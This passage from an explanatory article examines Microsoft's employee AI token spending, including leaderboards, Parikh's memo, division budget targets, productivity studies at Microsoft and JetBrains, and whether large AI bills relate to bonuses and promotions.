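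This is useful evidence against treating every large bill as waste, but a manager who describes a company's AI policy may not know which employees are inflating their use. The firm behind the article sells estimates of AI spending, so it stands to benefit from the article's argument that this spending will keep growing.

Microsoft may be one of the exceptions. It had a leaderboard, and at least some managers were told to consider AI use in reviews. Huang and colleagues blamed these kinds of incentives at Meta. Salesforce created a similar incentive. An engineer there told Gergely that a desktop tool showed an expected minimum spend of $170 a month across two coding products. Employees could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average.

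By the autumn of 2026, large technology companies were moving away from such measures. Agarwal and colleagues noted that Meta told engineers it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact, and that Amazon closed a usage leaderboard. In a LeadDev survey, only 19% of respondents rated tokenmaxxing effective, and 57% said it failed to measure real value.

### Jay Parikh's memo

On August 4, 2026, 404 Media reported on the email in which Parikh told employees that tokenmaxxing was not the goal and asked them to focus on results for customers and the business. ITPro reversed the meaning of the email's central sentence by printing "now" instead of "not".

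"We are optimizing for more impact per token," Parikh wrote in the memo, which TechRadar quoted, and he rejected the idea that the aim was to use fewer tokens. An engineer could therefore follow the memo and still have a large AI bill if the work justified it.

The email also announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would become the default model for internal use. A default affects people who don't choose a model themselves. At the travel-technology company in the SemiAnalysis interviews, for example, staff use Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet model unless they select the more expensive Opus.

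Sol's list price in early August was no lower than that of some obvious alternatives, although most coverage called it a cheaper model. Claude Opus 5 was cheaper for output, and GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, cost the same. Microsoft might have paid less than the list price, or Sol might have needed fewer tokens for the same task. Landymore gave the second explanation, calling Sol "less token-hungry". It isn't clear which model Sol replaced, so the saving is hard to estimate.

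A new model can also change how much people use AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, JetBrains engineers used about 45% more tokens in weeks when they used a newly released model than in other weeks with the same number of code changes. The model was different and JetBrains had no budget targets, but a similar increase at Microsoft could have cancelled out a lower price per token.

### Budget targets, caps and personal limits

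Reports of the new rules seem to contradict each other. TNW wrote that every Microsoft division has had an AI token "spending cap" since July, and 404 Media described new limits on engineers' spending. But Microsoft's guidelines call the division's figure an "AI token budget target" and add that "there is no target spend value being shared at this time", as quoted by TechRadar.

"Not shared" most likely means that each division had a target but Microsoft had not told employees the amount. The next sentence in the guidelines gives what many engineers spend per month, so the missing value may instead be a target for each person. Either way, employees had no published number to stay under.

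"Cap" seems too strong a word for what the guidelines describe. A cap stops spending at a fixed amount, while a manager can respond to a missed target by asking questions, finding more money or telling people to cut back. The guidelines let employees track their own spending, but there is no sign that their tools would stop working at a certain amount. On August 28, Ynetnews wrote that Microsoft was not known to have imposed a hard ceiling on individual engineers.

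The difference between a division target and a personal cap matters most for very large bills. Suppose a division has 1,000 employees and a target of $300,000 over 28 days, or $300 each. If one employee ran up a $28,000 bill, that would use 9% of the total, and the division could still meet its target if enough colleagues spent less than $300. Under a personal cap of $1,500, like Uber's, that employee would have needed an exception.

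Caps can stop useful work along with waste. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many tokens engineers would still have used in a week with no commits (saved sets of changes to a program's code). These tokens made up as much as 36% of use among the heaviest third of users, compared with about half among everyone else. The heaviest third also used 79% of all tokens, so a cap would mainly affect the people whose use was most closely tied to code. The researchers recommend that companies first try to make each call cheaper, for example by sending routine work to cheaper models. Microsoft chose its new default with the same aim.

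### Policy since August

In October, Microsoft was still trying to reduce its employees' use of Claude. This effort affects which models employees use more directly than how much they use AI overall.

LeadDev lists Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Uber among companies that "walked back or killed" their leaderboards, but it isn't clear whether Microsoft closed its leaderboard or only stopped promoting it. As of early December 2026, neither the amount of any division's target nor a general per-employee limit is publicly known. Microsoft could have changed its internal rules without announcing it.

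### Did the $28,000 bill lead to the budgets?

The budget targets and Parikh's memo came before the spreadsheet became news, which counts against Edison's claim that the $28,000 bill prompted the budgets. Landymore suggested more cautiously that the crackdown was "perhaps no coincidence". But Microsoft had already decided by May to cancel most of its Claude Code licences, at least partly over costs.

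Microsoft could have seen the bill in its own records before the leak. But for the bill to influence a budget that began in July, most of the spending would probably have had to happen by June, and the date of the entry is unknown. The bill was also small for a company of this size. Even if the employee had spent $28,000 in every 28-day period, the annual total of $364,000 would have been less than 0.04% of the $1 billion a year that Microsoft had planned to spend on Anthropic's technology. Rising costs across many employees are a much more convincing explanation for the budgets.

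### Did the budgets reduce the bills?

Budgets could have lowered the amounts in the spreadsheet, depending on when employees filled it in. A figure copied on July 10 would cover June 13 to July 10, and 18 of those 28 days came before July. A figure copied on August 20 would cover July 24 to August 20, entirely after the budget targets began and mostly after the memo became public.

Microsoft normally tells employees about their annual rewards in August, so many people may have filled in the sheet that month. If so, their bills would come from the period of the new policy. They still wouldn't show that the policy changed spending, because there are no comparable bills from the spring. Employees who didn't know their division's target may have used the tools as much as before, unless a manager asked them to use less.

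Differences in spending between divisions are even harder to connect to budgets. Azure's low median could be the result of a strict target, or the target could have been generous because Azure's engineers already used little AI.

### Whether more AI use goes with more output

Comparing heavy and light AI users can be misleading because they may differ in skill, role or kind of work. Two studies from 2026 reduce this problem by comparing the same engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter AI use.

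*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud + AI organization over 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. It counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot: suggestions made, suggestions accepted and prompts written. It compared the number of pull requests completed in weeks with similar amounts of coding and web-browsing time.

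| Copilot use in the week | Interactions | Share of all weeks studied | Completed pull requests compared with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.5% | – |
| Low | 1 to 41 | 22.6% | 21% more |
| Moderate | 42 to 164 | 22.5% | 39% more |
| High | 165 or more | 22.4% | 41% more |

Most of the increase came with low and moderate use. Going from moderate to high use involved many more interactions but made almost no further difference.

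The result doesn't seem to arise only because engineers use every tool more in weeks when they are especially productive or enthusiastic. Heilman and colleagues tested this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in programs such as Word and Outlook, and found that using it on more days made almost no difference to the number of pull requests. Engineers may still have chosen Copilot more often for easier tasks. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the product.

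The study ended before command-line agents became common at Microsoft, and it counted interactions instead of tokens or dollars. One prompt to an agent can start 100 calls to a model, so high Copilot use in 2025 might correspond to a modest AI bill in 2026.

Agarwal and colleagues compared token use with commits over five weeks for 404 of the JetBrains engineers. When engineers used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made about 10% more commits (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%). Delayed results don't seem to explain the small difference, because the link between tokens and commits disappeared after about four working days.

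Data from other companies show a similar pattern. One company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, and they increased them 2.09-fold, but the company's AI spending rose at least 20-fold. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that among customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, ten times the spending was associated with about 40% more output.

These results fit a four-month study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, which found that Microsoft engineers completed more pull requests in weeks when they used command-line agents and that this gain lasted throughout the study. Starting to use an AI tool can make a substantial difference, but each further increase in use adds less.

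A small increase in output can still be worth the money. Base pay in the Microsoft spreadsheet is about $8,500 to $21,500 over 28 days. If 10% more commits were worth 10% of an engineer's pay, the extra commits would be worth $850 to $2,150. Doubling a $300 bill would then be a good investment, and doubling CoreAI's $975 median would be reasonable for many engineers, but doubling a $28,000 bill would lose a lot of money.

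That calculation assumes that the extra tokens caused the extra commits, which neither study can establish. It also treats every commit as equally valuable. Commit counts leave out research, planning and code review, and the extra commits could contain worse code.

### Do the best engineers spend the most?

Some executives see high token use as a sign of a good engineer. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive, Munis reported. SemiAnalysis does not limit its own staff's spending because its top performers use a lot of tokens, according to Huang and colleagues.

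Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further, saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. At the Microsoft pay levels in the spreadsheet, that ratio, half of base pay, would be about $4,300 to $10,800 over 28 days. CoreAI's median spending is less than a quarter of the lower amount. Nvidia earns money when companies use more AI, so Huang has an interest in high spending.

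The examples from Meta and SemiAnalysis may be accurate but still not support a general rule. Skilled engineers may find more good uses for agents, or managers may give them larger budgets because they already do well. In either case, giving an average engineer the same number of tokens wouldn't produce the same results. At JetBrains, engineers who used ten times as many tokens as others made only about 30% more commits.

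Gergely wrote that Thawar found cost per token more informative than total spending at Shopify, where engineers with the highest cost per token often turned out to be doing in-depth work.

### AI bills and rewards

Business Insider found no meaningful link in the spreadsheet between AI bills and employees' bonus ratings, raises or chances of promotion. TNW concluded that using a lot of AI at Microsoft does not lead to better pay. The finding is evidence against a strong, simple link between large bills and large rewards, but the analysis could easily have missed a weaker one.

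The main problem is that rewards normally reflect a year of work, while each AI bill covers 28 days. Microsoft's fiscal year ended on June 30, so a bill from late July and August would fall outside the year managers had just reviewed. An engineer might have used agents heavily all winter, earned a good rating, and then spent most of those 28 days on holiday.

Four weeks is long enough to fairly show an engineer's current habits. At JetBrains, the group of engineers who used the most tokens stayed mostly the same over five weeks. But over a year, Microsoft's engineers gained and lost access to important tools, so someone with a large bill in August may hardly have used agents the previous autumn.

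A correlation shows how closely two things move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. (Negative values mean that one falls as the other rises.) Suppose that AI use over the whole year had a correlation of 0.3 with rewards, and that a 28-day bill had a correlation of 0.5 with the whole year's use. If the bill told us nothing else about rewards, its correlation with them would be:

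0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

A standard test would miss a correlation of 0.15 about one time in five with 350 randomly chosen employees, and about four times in five with 50 employees from a single division. Even when the test detected the correlation, it would look too weak to be meaningful. The two starting values are only examples, but they show how a moderate relationship over a year could be barely visible in the spreadsheet.

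A correlation based on dollar amounts would depend heavily on the few bills above $10,000, so one disappointing bonus for the employee with the $28,000 bill could hide a pattern among everyone else. Ranking the bills first would avoid this. Combining salespeople and engineers could also weaken a link that exists within each group. People with unusual pay outcomes may also have been more likely to take part.

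It is also quite plausible that no link existed. Managers are supposed to reward results, and the studies of engineers suggest that token use is a poor guide to results. An employee who doubled an AI bill for 10% more commits might not stand out from colleagues, and one who doubled it by building throwaway prototypes would have nothing more to show in a review.

Liuson's email to managers is a reason to expect that AI use affects ratings, but the amount spent may not matter. A manager may only want to see that an employee uses AI regularly. In that case, going from spending nothing to spending $100 could help an employee's rating, while going from $300 to $3,000 would make no difference. The spreadsheet is unlikely to show this effect, because employees who used no AI had little reason to fill in the column.
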